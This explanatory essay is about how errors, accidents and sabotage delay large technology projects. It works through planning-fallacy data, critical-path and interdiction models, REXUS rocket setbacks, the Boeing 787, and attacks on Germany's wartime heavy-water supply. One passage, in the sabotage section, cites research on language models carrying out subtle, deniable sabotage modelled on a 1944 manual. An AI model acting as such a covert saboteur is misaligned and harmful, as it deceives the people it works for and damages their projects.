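# Human error, sabotage and accidents as causes of delay in transformative technology

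## What a delay is and what causes one

A transformative technology is one that people expect to change economies, warfare or daily life on a large scale. Nuclear energy is the usual historical example, and advanced AI is the one governments and companies now argue about. Projects to build such technologies are long and expensive, and some lose months or years to an engineer's mistake, a fire, a failed test or a deliberate attack. Historians, accident investigators, economists and AI policy researchers have tried to work out how much time projects lose this way. Their answers often differ, partly because people use the word "delay" for two different quantities.

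In the strict sense, a delay is the time between when something would have happened without the setback and when it did happen. Nobody can observe the first date, so an analyst has to estimate it, and that estimate is the baseline. A slip is the time between the planned date and the actual date, whatever the cause. A slip is easy to measure because it requires only the announced date and the actual one, and company statements and news reports usually call it the delay.

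A fire may hold up one laboratory for a year without delaying its field, because another laboratory develops the technology first. Field-level delay is the delay to the first arrival of a technology anywhere. How much of a project's lost time becomes field-level delay depends on races between projects and on slack, the time a task can run late without moving the completion date.

### Why slip usually overstates the damage

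Slip and delay would be equal if planners forecast accurately, but mostly they do not. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work ran late.

Much of the evidence on large projects comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, who collects records of their planned and actual costs and dates. For a public inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric dam, Flyvbjerg and Budzier compared the planned and actual time from the decision to build to the first day of commercial operation (*Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, 2019). Of the 249 dams with usable dates, 80 per cent finished late. The average overrun was 42 per cent of the planned time, and the median was 27 per cent. Nuclear power stations overran by an average of 65 per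 cent, and 93 per cent of them finished late. Railways overran by an average of 48 per cent and roads by 20 per cent, while solar plants on average finished on time.

One of their cases, a tunnel at Niagara, shows how late a carefully planned project can finish. The owner approved the tunnel in 2004 and expected to finish it in the autumn of 2009. Its risk analysts added a reserve of 36 weeks to the tunnelling schedule, which they thought would give 90 per cent certainty. The tunnel entered service in March 2013, 42 months late.

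Suppose a company plans to build a nuclear station in six years, has a fire on the site, and finishes after eleven, five years late. With an average overrun, the station would have taken 9.9 years without the fire. On that baseline the fire added about one year, and most of the delay came from the planners' optimism.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier argue that the root causes of overruns are optimism and the political wish to get a project approved, not bad geology, bad weather or changes of scope. They reject honest error as an explanation because estimates miss so consistently in one direction. Their claim, however, is about slip against the plan. Bad rock still makes a tunnel open later than it would have in good rock, and that is a real delay however foolish the plan was. A setback can explain little of a project's slip and still delay it by a year.

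*Forecast errors and welfare conclusions based on the Flyvbjerg database* describes Flyvbjerg's collection as the most extensive in existence but not freely accessible, so outsiders cannot easily check it. Newer figures are consistent with his findings. The Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) reports that half of all projects were on or under budget but only 8 per cent were both on budget and on time, so only about one in six of the projects that kept to their budget also kept to their date. But these figures come from Alexander Budzier, Flyvbjerg's co-author on the dams study, so they are hardly independent confirmation.

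### Error, accident and sabotage

Human error here means an unintended mistake in design, calculation, construction or operation. The British psychologist James Reason divided people's unsafe acts into four classes. In a slip, someone has the right plan but carries it out wrongly, for instance by closing the wrong valve. (This is different from a slip in a schedule.) In a lapse, someone forgets a step. In a mistake, someone does what they meant to do, but the plan is wrong, as when an engineer works carefully from a bad formula. In a violation, someone knowingly breaks a rule, usually to save time or effort. Violations don't fit neatly under "error" because they are deliberate, but they differ from sabotage because the person doesn't intend harm.

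These classes of error differ in how much time they cause projects to lose, because some errors stay hidden longer than others. Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that the system meets the need it was built for. Verification tends to catch slips and lapses, because they make the work depart from the specification. A mistake in the specification itself can pass every such check, and years of work may depend on it by the time someone finds it.

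An accident is an unintended harmful event. It may follow from one error, from several, or from none that anyone can single out. The American sociologist Charles Perrow addressed the last possibility in his theory of "normal accidents". He looked at systems that are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways operators cannot fully follow, and tightly coupled, meaning that one event sets off the next before anyone can step in. He argued in 1984 that small failures in such a system will sooner or later combine into a large one that no single person caused. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what past disasters can teach AI developers, takes an even stronger point from later safety research, that accidents can happen when every component works as specified.

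Kroll and colleagues also warn against concluding from this that disasters are freak events which nobody could have foreseen. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, people at NASA and its contractors knew that the shuttle's rubber seals could fail, but the organisation did not act on that knowledge. So an accident with no single culprit may still have been avoidable. Restarting work after such an accident is difficult, however. Engineers can replace a single broken part and carry on, but when the cause lies in how the parts or the departments interact, it is much harder to tell when the problem has gone away.

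Sabotage is deliberate damage or interference, by an insider or an outsider, meant to slow or stop a project, and it can be subtle. In 1944 the US Office of Strategic Services, the wartime forerunner of the CIA, issued a *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* for civilians in enemy territory. *Killer Apps* (Feldman, Dant and Foulds, 2024) describes how the manual encouraged small acts that looked innocent, such as those of an uncooperative telephone operator, a bumbling train conductor or a middle manager who insists on every rule. Together, these acts were meant to produce confusion, inefficiency and even accidents. The paper is about a modern version of the tactic that uses language models, and Feldman and colleagues think its effects would be very hard to tell from ordinary disorganisation.

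A saboteur who follows the manual well leaves behind what looks like a badly run office. The number of known cases of sabotage is therefore a minimum, and saboteurs may have caused some of the delays that historians attribute to incompetence. Managers can also find it convenient to blame an enemy for delays they caused themselves.

### How a setback turns into lost time

Setbacks delay projects in several ways. They can destroy assets, cause a stand-down (a halt in work while people investigate and correct a failure), force a redesign, prompt new rules, or reduce a project's money or people's trust in it. They also lead to precautions that slow all later work. REXUS (Rocket Experiments for University Students), a small European programme, illustrates most of these. It flies student experiments on sounding rockets, which climb to 80 or 90 kilometres and fall back without reaching orbit. The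 rockets launch from Esrange, a space centre in northern Sweden run by the Swedish Space Corporation (SSC).

When people can improvise a substitute for a damaged asset, the time needed to rebuild it sets only an upper limit on the delay. In August 2021 a fire broke out at Esrange during a ground test of a rocket motor and destroyed part of a launch pad, according to The Local's *Fire tears through northern Swedish space research centre* (2021). Sounding rockets were flying again on 6 December, about three months later, after staff had adapted buildings meant for balloons, mended cabling and put in new safety systems (SSC, 2021). The burnt launch tower took far longer to return to use. European Spaceflight's *SSC Returns Esrange Launch Tower to Service After Fire* describes its first launch after refurbishment, which came at least fifteen months after the fire.

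Stand-downs vary even more in length. *First Triple REXUS Campaign* (Schüttauf, Hassenpflug and Koudele, 2019) describes two failures in the REXUS rocket programme. On 12 March 2018 REXUS 24 malfunctioned in flight. Safety officers held its twin, REXUS 23, until a board had found the root cause, and REXUS 23 flew on 4 March 2019, 51 weeks after the failure. Its parachute failed to fill, and the payload hit the ground at 55 to 60 metres per second. Investigators found the cause on the spot, a loop of thread that had not torn as it should, and judged it unlikely to happen again, and the next rocket flew a week after the crash.

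The difference is due partly to how quickly people found the cause and partly to the launch schedule. The programme launches two rockets a year, normally in one campaign, so a rocket that misses its campaign may wait a year for the next even if the investigation takes a few months. A short setback can cause a similarly long delay in any project that depends on a launch season, a budget year or a slot at a shared facility.

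The hard landing also forced some redesign. The engineers had planned to reuse REXUS 23's electronics and parachute section on REXUS 26 but no longer could. They used the equivalent parts from REXUS 25 instead. Because these were built differently, the engineers had to reconfigure the rocket, write new checking procedures, send for another parachute and rebalance the vehicle. They finished the checks on 18 March, two days after the whole campaign was due to end.

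New rules and lasting precautions are harder to see in a schedule. Regulators can ground a whole fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX for well over a year after fatal crashes. Once flying resumes, an extra inspection or checklist may take very little time, but it adds that time at every use for as long as the rule stands. Planners build the new step into the next schedule, so it almost immediately stops counting as slip, and an analyst who measures only slip will miss it.

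Losses of money and trust are even harder to date, because a wary funder may approve less the following year. Waiting also does damage. ESA's *REXUS 27 and 28 research rockets launched* (2023) describes student teams, held up for more than two years, who had to ask whether their hardware would survive storage and train newcomers on it.

Some attacks and accidents backfire, meaning that they lead to more effort and faster progress than before. A government may respond to an attack on a neglected laboratory by giving it more money, better staff and a hidden site. An accident may expose a design flaw before engineers copy it into ten more machines. The project can lose a year at first and more than regain it later. The delay over the whole period is then negative, but an estimate that counts only the wrecked equipment would show a positive delay.

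### Four baselines

Every estimate of a delay depends on what the analyst thinks would otherwise have happened. Most analysts use one of four baselines, and sometimes they do not say which.

The project's own plan is the most convenient baseline because it is written down and predates the setback, but it is subject to all the optimism described above. It also tends to have several versions, and an analyst who measures from the original completion date will get a longer delay than one who measures from the date in force the week before the accident.

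An analyst can instead measure how fast the work was going before the setback and extend that trend. This avoids relying on the planners' hopes, but progress is seldom steady, and a programme that slows after an accident may have been about to reach a harder stage anyway. The earlier trend can also mislead because managers who hurry raise both the pace of work and the chance of an accident. The months just before a failure may therefore show a pace that nobody could have kept up, and extending it makes the delay look longer than it was.

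Comparable projects give a third baseline, the one used for the imaginary nuclear station. The result depends heavily on which projects count as comparable, as the gap between roads and nuclear plants shows. The average for these projects already includes delays from their own fires and strikes, so subtracting it can hide part of the delay under study. Averages can also be poor guides when a few cases are extreme. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) found that computing projects came in over and under budget about equally often, and the most common result was close to the estimate, yet the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8. One job budgeted at 1,500 dollars cost 425,000. These figures are for costs, but the dams' schedules show a milder version of the same pattern, which is why their average overrun is so far above their median.

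Budzier regards the claim "this project is unique" as the biggest warning sign of a large cost overrun, because teams that believe this stop learning from other people's records. That seems right for most projects, but it is less clear for the first machine of its kind. A transformative technology may have no close precedent, and the choice of the nearest comparison group may be subjective.

The remaining baseline is a rival project that worked in the same conditions but did not suffer the setback. This comparison comes closest to an experiment, but the setback usually affects rivals too. They may stop to check for the same fault, hire the other project's staff, or speed up or ease off when they see it struggling.

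### A small worked example

Daedalus 2 was a student experiment from Würzburg, Germany, that tested landing from space on freely spinning rotor blades instead of a parachute. It flew on REXUS 29 on 1 April 2023. The team write in *Daedalus 2* (2024) that such a project usually takes about two years and that theirs took just over five. They attribute the delay to an earlier rocket's malfunction, the COVID-19 pandemic, the Esrange fire and the war in Ukraine.

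Compared with similar projects, then, the team lost about three years. Its launch slipped just over two years from the planned date, and the other year passed before there was a plan. ESA's *New student teams selected for REXUS/BEXUS* (2019) lists Daedalus 2 among the experiments chosen for REXUS 29 and 30, and SpaceMaster's *ASTER Selected for REXUS 30 Launch* (2025), about another team in the same campaign, gives the planned launch date as March 2021.

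The malfunction may explain that missing year. According to WüSpace, the student association behind the project, the first Daedalus experiment flew on REXUS 23, the rocket that safety officers had held for 51 weeks. The programme turned down Daedalus 2's first application. The selectors may have wanted to see the first experiment fly before they accepted a second, in which case the hold made the team miss one yearly round of selection. But selectors reject applications for many reasons, and even if this was the reason, the delay was probably shorter than a year. Teams in the previous round were due to fly on REXUS 27 and 28 in March 2020, but the pandemic delayed them too, until November 2022. With a place in that round, Daedalus 2 would have reached space about five months earlier.

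The same programme also flies student experiments on balloons, which offer a fairly good comparison for estimating how long the pandemic delayed REXUS 29. The balloon teams from Daedalus 2's round had expected to launch in October 2020 but flew on 29 and 30 September 2021, and ESA's *Student-built experiments launched on stratospheric balloons BEXUS 30 & 31* (2021) attributes the extra year solely to the pandemic. If the pandemic delayed rockets and balloons equally, it pushed REXUS 29 from March 2021 to about the spring of 2022.

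In that case the fire may not have delayed Daedalus 2 at all, because rockets were flying from Esrange again by December 2021. If the programme had hoped to launch REXUS 29 in the autumn of 2021, the fire delayed it by several months. To know which is true, we would need the launch date that was scheduled just before the fire.

The start of the war's effect is easier to date than its end. On 3 March 2022, SSC's *Rocket campaigns postponed at Esrange* (2022) announced that REXUS 29 and 30 would be postponed because of the "geopolitical situation in Europe", while balloon flights went ahead. Student rockets were flying again by November, but REXUS 29 waited nearly five months more, and it is unclear whether this was because of the war, the queue or the season. The organisers also explain the late flights of REXUS 27 and 28 slightly differently. ESA names the pandemic and the fire, and SSC's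 *More student experiments launched from Esrange* (2022) adds the war.

Better records would fill some of these gaps, but they would not make it possible to divide the delay neatly among its causes. Without the pandemic, REXUS 29 would have flown in March 2021, five months before the fire and a year before the war affected the launch calendar. By the strict definition, the pandemic therefore caused the whole two-year delay. Without the war, the rocket would have flown in about the spring of 2022, so the war caused one year of delay. Both figures are correct, but they add up to three years because both include the second year, when the war prolonged a delay that the pandemic had started.

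## How models turn a setback into a delay

The causes of the Daedalus 2 delay overlapped because one setback happened while the team was still waiting out another. Setbacks overlap in a similar way in any project that runs several strands of work at once. If one strand is already late, a setback on another may not delay the project any further. Engineers have been able to calculate this with the critical path method since the late 1950s, and formal models of sabotage extend that method.

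### The critical path

A planner lists the project's tasks, how long each takes, and which tasks must finish before others can start. The longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, sets the completion date. Tasks off the critical path have some slack, meaning they can run somewhat late without delaying the project. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, explains these terms in its *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015). One chapter, GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, warns that calculated slack is only an estimate, partly because task durations are uncertain.

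Suppose a reactor takes 22 months to build and its fuel takes 20 months to make, and both must be ready before a 6-month test. Construction is on the critical path, the project finishes in month 28, and the fuel has two months of slack. If the fuel plant loses five months, the fuel arrives in month 25, the test ends in month 31, and the project is three months late. In general, a setback of d months to a task with s months of slack delays the project by d − s months, or not at all if d is less than s.

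The formula covers one setback at a time, with everything else going to plan. Two setbacks together can delay a project by more or less than the sum of their separate delays. A five-month loss in construction would delay the project by five months on its own, and a five-month loss in fuel would delay it by three, but together they would delay it by only five. Two separate three-month losses in fuel would delay it by one month each on their own but by four months together, because the first uses up all the slack. An analyst who adds up the separate delays can easily get the wrong total, and needs the schedule to know whether it is too high or too low.

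A setback can also move slack from one task to another. After the five-month fuel loss, the fuel is on the critical path and the builders have three months to spare. They may sensibly cut overtime and finish in month 25 as well. The records would then show construction three months late, and a later reader could blame the builders for a delay they did not cause.

### From one project to a race

How long a setback delays the field depends only on the earliest completion date among the projects. Suppose the leader would finish in month 28 and the follower in month 31. A 12-month setback would move the leader's completion to month 40, so the follower would finish first and the field would be delayed by three months. A ten-year setback to the leader would also delay the field by three months, and a setback to the follower alone would not delay it at all. A setback that affects only the leader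 can't delay the field by more than the leader's head start, so an estimate for AI, for example, needs to include how far the leading developer is ahead of its rivals.

This calculation assumes that both projects are building the same thing and that the setback doesn't affect the follower. If both depend on the same damaged supplier and each loses 12 months, the field loses 12 months too. A follower that relies on the leader's published results may also slow down when the leader stops publishing them.

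The calculation also assumes that the follower does not react to the setback. If the follower hires the leader's idle engineers and finishes in month 27, the setback has brought the technology forward by a month.

Finally, it treats the dates as known. Suppose the follower is equally likely to finish in month 25 or month 37, which still averages 31. If the follower finishes in month 25, it would have won anyway, so the leader's setback doesn't delay the field. If it finishes in month 37, the setback causes a nine-month delay. The average delay is four and a half months, 50% more than the estimate from the single date. When the lead is short and the setback long, as here, using a best guess for each date tends to understate the expected delay.

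### What an attacker would choose

Interdiction models are used to find the setbacks that would delay a project most. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) models a country that wants its first nuclear weapons as soon as possible and an outside power that wants to delay them. The outside power moves first and chooses a few tasks to disrupt through an embargo, sabotage or a military strike. Each of those tasks then takes a fixed amount of time longer. The worked case uses only non-military actions.

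The project manager sees what has happened and replans. He can spend more to speed up some tasks, within a fixed budget, and he can choose among three technologies for one stage of the work. The model calculates the manager's fastest remaining plan for each possible attack and selects the attack for which that plan takes longest.

Attacking a task with slack can delay a project more than attacking any critical task. Military planners who saw the problem typically assumed that the best targets were the critical tasks that an attack would delay longest. Brown and colleagues give a counterexample in which an attack on any one of the critical tasks would delay the project by two weeks. Another task has two weeks of slack, but an attack would delay it by six weeks, so by the formula the project would finish four weeks late.

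The full case has about 200 tasks and 600 dependencies, and the project takes 260 weeks without interference. The table gives the completion time after the worst attack for two sizes of the manager's budget. Where it gives a range, the lower figure is the completion time after the worst attack the computer found, and no attack could delay completion beyond the upper figure.

| Attacks allowed | Weeks to finish, budget of $380 million | Weeks to finish, budget of $480 million |
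|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 260 |
| 1 | 316 | 312–316 |
| 2 | 350 | 340 |
| 3 | 352–374 | 352–364 |
| 4 | 368–387 | 368–377 |

With the smaller budget, the first attack adds 56 weeks and the second about 34. After two attacks, increasing the budget by $100 million, or a quarter, saves the manager only about ten weeks, or 3 per cent of the total time. The costs are fictitious, so the dollar amounts mean little in themselves.

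Brown and colleagues also tested how much secrecy matters. With two attacks, the project takes 356 weeks if the manager never notices them and keeps to his old plan, and 348 if he knows about them and replans as well as he can. This comparison is separate from the table, where two attacks give 350 or 340 weeks depending on the budget. Replanning saves only eight weeks, and they conclude that the project has weak points the manager cannot avoid.

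That result depends partly on an assumption that favors the attacker. With an allowance of one attack, the attacker can delay one task in each of the three technologies, because it is assumed to know which technology the manager has chosen by the time it acts. The manager therefore gains little by switching. If the attacker had to guess, it would sometimes guess wrong, and replanning would then save more time.

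The model limits the attacker by requiring it to choose all its targets before the project begins. Brown and colleagues point out that an attacker that kept some attacks in reserve could do at least as well. A later attack might also destroy finished work that the manager would have to repeat. The published case therefore cannot show whether early or late attacks cause more delay, a question that comparisons of real attacks address.

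*Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* (Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2015) treats task durations as random rather than known to everyone. A PERT network is a chart of tasks and their dependencies. The two sides compete over the project's expected length.

Results like these describe deliberate attacks much better than accidents. An attacker picks the target that causes the longest delay, while a fire or a design error may hit a task with plenty of slack. In the nuclear case, every worst-case attack the computer found included the same task, which all three technologies need, and an accident would hit that task only by chance. The figures in the table are therefore an upper limit for accidents that delay the same number of tasks by the same amounts.

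### When one cause slows several tasks

A supplier's failure can slow every task that needs its parts, but Brown and colleagues treat each task's delay as a separate event. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2026), in *The Project Scheduling Interdiction Problem with Delay Groups*, sort tasks into groups that share a cause of delay, such as a common supplier or a team of specialists. In their model, an attacker can hit only a limited number of groups, and each hit may slow several tasks.

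Their small example has eight tasks in three groups and takes 13 time units. Slowing the tasks in any one group raises that to 15, so the three groups look equally dangerous. Slowing the worst pair of groups raises it to 18, an increase of five units, although their separate effects add up to only four. As with the two losses on the reactor fuel, the reason is slack. The chain of tasks that sets the 18-unit finish contains one slowed task from each of the two groups, and it began with at least one unit of slack, which would have absorbed part of the delay from either group alone.

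A shared cause delays a project most when the tasks it affects follow one another. Suppose a parts shortage adds two months each to construction and fuel production in the reactor example. The project finishes two months late, because these tasks run at the same time. If the shortage also adds two months to the test, which comes after them, the project finishes four months late.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the idea with the Boeing 787 airliner. Its assembly relied on about fifty main suppliers, and shortages of shared parts, especially fasteners, slowed many assembly tasks at the same time. These slowdowns accumulated from one task to the next and led to years of delay. Wu and colleagues argue that managers should look in advance for the worst combination of failures, as an attacker would, even though nobody attacked the 787 project.

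The fasteners made up about 3 per cent of the aircraft's total cost, according to Anupindi's *Boeing* (2009), a business-school case study. Boeing announced five delays over two years and postponed the first test flight, and Anupindi names an industry-wide fastener shortage as one cause. The trade publication SCDigest describes how Boeing unveiled the first aircraft with 1,000 temporary fasteners, which workers then had to replace. The temporary fasteners allowed the aircraft to take shape on time, but workers had to do part of the assembly twice.

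It is unclear how much of the 787's delay came from fasteners, because other problems contributed and the announced delays are measured against Boeing's own schedule. Wu and colleagues test their methods on randomly generated projects, not on the 787, so the 787's delay makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show that their model would have predicted it.

### Winning back lost time

GAO's *Strategies for Recovery and Acceleration* lists the usual ways managers try to make up a delay before a project ends. "Crashing" means putting more people or money into a task so that it finishes sooner. It costs more, and the quality may suffer if less experienced people do the work in a hurry. "Fast tracking" means running tasks in parallel that would ideally follow one another. It can overload staff and add risk, since people may have to start the second task before they know how the first turned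 out. These methods bring the finish date forward only if they save time on the critical path.

For this reason each month tends to cost more to recover than the last. In the example of the five-month fuel loss, suppose it costs $10 million to speed up fuel production by a month, $15 million for construction and $40 million for the test. The first three months cost $10 million each to recover. By then fuel production and construction both take 22 months, so the managers have to speed up both to save a fourth month, which costs $25 million. *Simple $k$-crashing Plan with a Good Approximation Ratio* (2024) shows that, in general, shortening a project by k units of time costs at least k times as much as the cheapest way of shortening it by one. Some months cannot be recovered at any price, because each task has a minimum duration.

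A project that fully recovers from a setback has no delay, strictly speaking, but the setback has still cost it money and may have used up its reserve of time. GAO warns that using this reserve early makes a late finish more likely, so a setback that causes no delay itself may make the next delay longer.

### Lost months and slower progress

The setbacks so far each add a fixed delay. Others slow all later work, as a new inspection rule or the loss of experienced staff might. A project running at four-fifths of its former pace takes a quarter longer to finish the remaining work. With 24 months of work left, this permanent slowdown adds six months, the same as a six-month halt. With 60 months left, it adds 15 months, while the halt still adds six.

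The slower pace is also harder to notice at first. Three months after the event, the halted project is three months behind and the slowed one is less than three weeks behind. Someone comparing them then would probably worry more about the halted project, even though the slowed one will end up with the longer delay.

Slack doesn't protect against a general slowdown, because the critical path gets longer too. If the whole reactor project runs at four-fifths of its planned pace from the start, construction takes 27.5 months and the test takes 7.5, so the project finishes in month 35, seven months late. In a race, a slowdown that affects only the leader delays the field by at most the leader's three-month lead, but a rule that slows both projects equally delays it by the full seven months.

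Wu and colleagues capture part of this difference. They note that manufacturers kept producing at a reduced pace during the chip shortage of 2020 to 2023, and tasks in their model likewise slow down instead of stopping. But they model the slowdown as extra time on particular tasks, so it ends when those tasks are finished, whereas a permanently lower pace also lengthens work not yet scheduled.

### What the models cannot supply

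Finding out what a project's tasks are and how they depend on one another is much harder than doing the computation these models require. On random projects of about 5,000 tasks, Wu and colleagues' approximate methods took seconds and came very close to the best answers that a commercial solver found.

Even the people running a project may not know which setbacks will delay it. GAO's *Common Barriers to a Valid Critical Path* describes a US immigration agency's modernisation programme that had 18 schedules. GAO assessed two of them, and neither had a valid critical path. In one, more than 60 per cent of the remaining tasks had missing or incomplete links to other tasks. An air traffic programme, which worked in six-month rounds, had seven tasks with over 1,300 working days of slack, or about five years. Slack that large usually means someone has left out a link to another task.

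One missing task can change the estimated delay. Suppose the reactor's planners forgot a three-month inspection of the fuel. The fuel chain actually takes 23 months, so it is the critical path, and the project would have finished in month 29 without the loss. A five-month loss on the fuel therefore delays the project by five months instead of three.

Wu and colleagues argue that managers of one-off projects cannot estimate the probabilities of joint delays but can say which tasks share a dependency and roughly how long the delays might be. That is reasonable for managers, but outsiders usually know less, and a foreign government studying a secret programme may not know even the dependencies or the rough length of the delays. Brown and colleagues had to imagine a country, and they took the task network and the length of each delay from their own earlier paper.

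The modeller must also specify how people will respond. In Brown and colleagues' model, the manager immediately knows what has gone wrong and finds the best new plan. Real managers may spend months looking for the cause and may fix the wrong thing, so the real delay can be longer than the modelled one. Managers can also hide their work. Wu and colleagues cite earlier models in which the manager of a secret project pays for deception to shorten the time the project is exposed.

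Assuming a fixed budget errs in the other direction. In the nuclear case, the manager has the same money after the attack as before it, but a real government can double the budget or cancel the programme. The model can estimate how many weeks extra money would save, but the user has to guess whether the government would spend it.

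## What histories of sabotaged nuclear programmes show

Historians can replace some of a modeller's guesses with records of what governments did. Two nuclear programmes have left enough evidence to test rival explanations of their delays. Germany's uranium project of 1939 to 1945 suffered a measurement error and then Allied attacks, and several hundred of its scientific reports survive. A cyberattack hit Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in about 2009, when international inspectors were regularly counting its centrifuges, and Israel and the United States bombed the plant in 2025.

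### Bothe and the graphite

The German army's weapons office set up the uranium project soon after the invasion of Poland in September 1939. Its physicists wanted to build a reactor, in which uranium nuclei split and release neutrons that split other nuclei. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. The practical choices were heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and graphite, a form of carbon.

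A material's absorption cross section, given here in millibarns, measures how readily it absorbs neutrons. Werner Heisenberg, the project's best-known theorist, predicted 3 millibarns for carbon, and Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a carbon reactor could work only if the figure was no higher than 7.8. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity. They packed bricks of it into a sphere and measured how far neutrons spread through it, which gave an absorption of 9.2 millibarns. They then burned some of the graphite and found that impurities in the ash accounted for 1.7 of this. That left 7.5 for the carbon itself, give or take 1, and Bothe concluded that carbon was hardly usable.

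*Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor work in several countries, gives the conventional account, in which Bothe's error led the Germans to drop graphite as a moderator, so they had to rely on heavy water from Norway. Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted that supply. But physicists have disagreed about what the error was. In a 1967 interview, Heisenberg blamed air trapped between the bricks. Rudolf Peierls, quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), thought Bothe had measured correctly but his graphite contained impurities too slight for chemists to detect.

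Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reanalysed Bothe's graphite experiment with modern data. Bothe had used the formula σₐ = 1/(3N²σₛL²), where σₐ is the absorption cross section, N is the number of atoms per unit volume, σₛ measures how readily carbon deflects neutrons, and L measures how far the neutrons spread. German and American physicists both used a 1935 measurement of σₛ that was almost a fifth too low, so both overestimated the absorption. With the modern value of σₛ, the absorption cross section of Bothe's graphite is 7.7 millibarns.

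Park and colleagues also tested the two explanations, trapped air and boron. If air had filled even 1 per cent of the sphere, the absorption would have been 17.7 millibarns, so trapped air cannot have mattered much. Boron can explain the result. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist in Göttingen, later found about seven boron atoms per million in this kind of graphite, along with a trace of cadmium. A simulation with those impurities matched Bothe's corrected figure to within 1 per cent. Bothe had looked for boron in the ash and missed it, because some boron escapes as gas when graphite burns, a process scientists did not fully understand until the 1950s.

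Bothe was badly wrong about pure carbon, which absorbs about 3.15 millibarns, but nearly right about the material Germany could buy. That material absorbed 7.7 millibarns, just inside Höcker's limit, and a reactor made from it would have had to be too much larger than the first American one to be practical.

The German army rejected graphite even though it knew at least part of the correction to Bothe's error. Hanle reported the boron in April 1941, three months after the test. In its formal review of the project, dated 28 February 1942, the army acknowledged the impurities but still ruled out carbon because it considered it "practically impossible" to make it any purer. This is hard to reconcile with the conventional account that Germany gave up graphite because of Bothe's error.

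Scientists on the American project ran into the same puzzle. In January 1941 Enrico Fermi burned some American graphite and found less than half the boron absorption that a manufacturer's physicist had measured by another method. His colleague Leo Szilard suspected that boron was escaping as the graphite burned. The manufacturer's physicist replied that any such loss would be small, much as Bothe had reasoned.

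The Americans got past this problem mainly because they had better materials. In the winter of 1941–42 two physicists visited a graphite company that had found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. The government then gave graphite the highest production priority of the war, and manufacturers ran their furnaces hotter and longer to drive out other impurities. Fermi's reactor started on 2 December 1942. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steelmakers were short of any coke.

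Park and colleagues conclude that the Germans abandoned graphite because of a calculated assessment of shortages and wartime priorities, not a scientific error. That fits the army's decision in 1942 better than it fits events in 1941. Bothe had blamed carbon itself rather than impurities, which gave his colleagues little reason to look for purer graphite, so Germany may have lost a year of searching because of his error. But the Americans, with much better raw materials, took more than three years to get from their first enquiries to a working reactor. A German search would probably have failed or finished late in the war, in which case the error caused little or no delay.

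The historian Mark Walker, in *Nazis and the Bomb*, also rejects the idea that Bothe's mistake led Germany to use heavy water. In his view, the project chose heavy water because a plant in occupied Norway seemed able to supply enough for the first stage of development at fairly low cost.

### The attacks on heavy water

The physicist Per Dahl notes in *Heavy Water and the Wartime Race for Nuclear Energy* that only Germany's programme staked everything on heavy water. A tonne of ordinary water contains only about 150 grams of it. Norsk Hydro's plant at Vemork, near Rjukan, could extract it in quantity because the company already used cheap hydroelectric power to split huge amounts of water for making fertiliser. Nobody else in Europe had a comparable plant, so the Allies had a single target.

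*The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995) describes four operations against the heavy water supply. The first, on 19 November 1942, failed completely. Two aircraft left Scotland towing gliders carrying British soldiers, and both gliders and one aircraft crashed. Forty-one men died, some of them killed by the Germans after capture.

On 28 February 1943, nine Norwegian soldiers blew up the part of the plant that brought heavy water to high concentration. Repairs took one and a half to two months, but the plant produced no heavy water for five months. It probably needed the remaining time to build the concentration back up, because heavy water becomes purer only gradually as it passes through the cells. An estimate based only on repair time would have missed more than half of the delay.

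The third attack, by contrast, did little damage to its target but led to a permanent loss of output. On 16 November 1943, 173 American bombers hit the factory, the power station and the pipelines, killing 21 Norwegians. The high-concentration plant, which was in the cellar, was almost undamaged. The Germans nevertheless decided to stop production at Vemork and send the partly concentrated stocks to Germany, presumably because they expected more raids.

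Three saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the heavy water stocks across Lake Tinn on 20 February 1944. Most of the stocks sank with it, and 14 Norwegians and four German soldiers died. Later that year the Germans dismantled the equipment and shipped it to Germany.

The Norwegian engineer Jomar Brun calculated that Germany received 2.5 tonnes of heavy water from Vemork and might have received about twice as much without the attacks. His figure combines the effects of all the operations, which would be difficult to separate. The ferry was carrying stocks only because the Germans had closed the plant. If they had kept it open, the five months lost in 1943 would have been a larger share of the total damage.

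### What Germany would have done with more heavy water

The German project never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, so historians have no actual date to compare with a baseline. They can ask only whether, without sabotage, the project would have succeeded before the war ended, and the answer differs for a reactor and a bomb.

With more heavy water, Germany might well have built a working reactor. Walker notes that the scientists had only enough for one or two large experiments at a time, and that their final design almost sustained a chain reaction. Njølstad and colleagues consider the shortage a plausible cause of the failure, along with the project's low priority and the bombing of Germany. They also report that France later relied on about 7 tonnes of Norwegian heavy water for a reactor that made plutonium, which can be used in bombs. A first experimental reactor can run on less,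 but even the 5 tonnes that Germany might have received would have been modest for a weapons programme.

A bomb was much further away, and the Germans had stopped trying to build one before the first attack. In the winter of 1941–42, after the Soviet counterattack near Moscow and America's entry into the war, the army asked its scientists when it could expect nuclear weapons. They answered that a bomb was possible in principle but would take great resources and not be ready soon. The army decided to continue the work in laboratories but not expand it to an industrial scale. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that he asked again in 1942, heard that a bomb would take three or four years, and dropped the project by the autumn.

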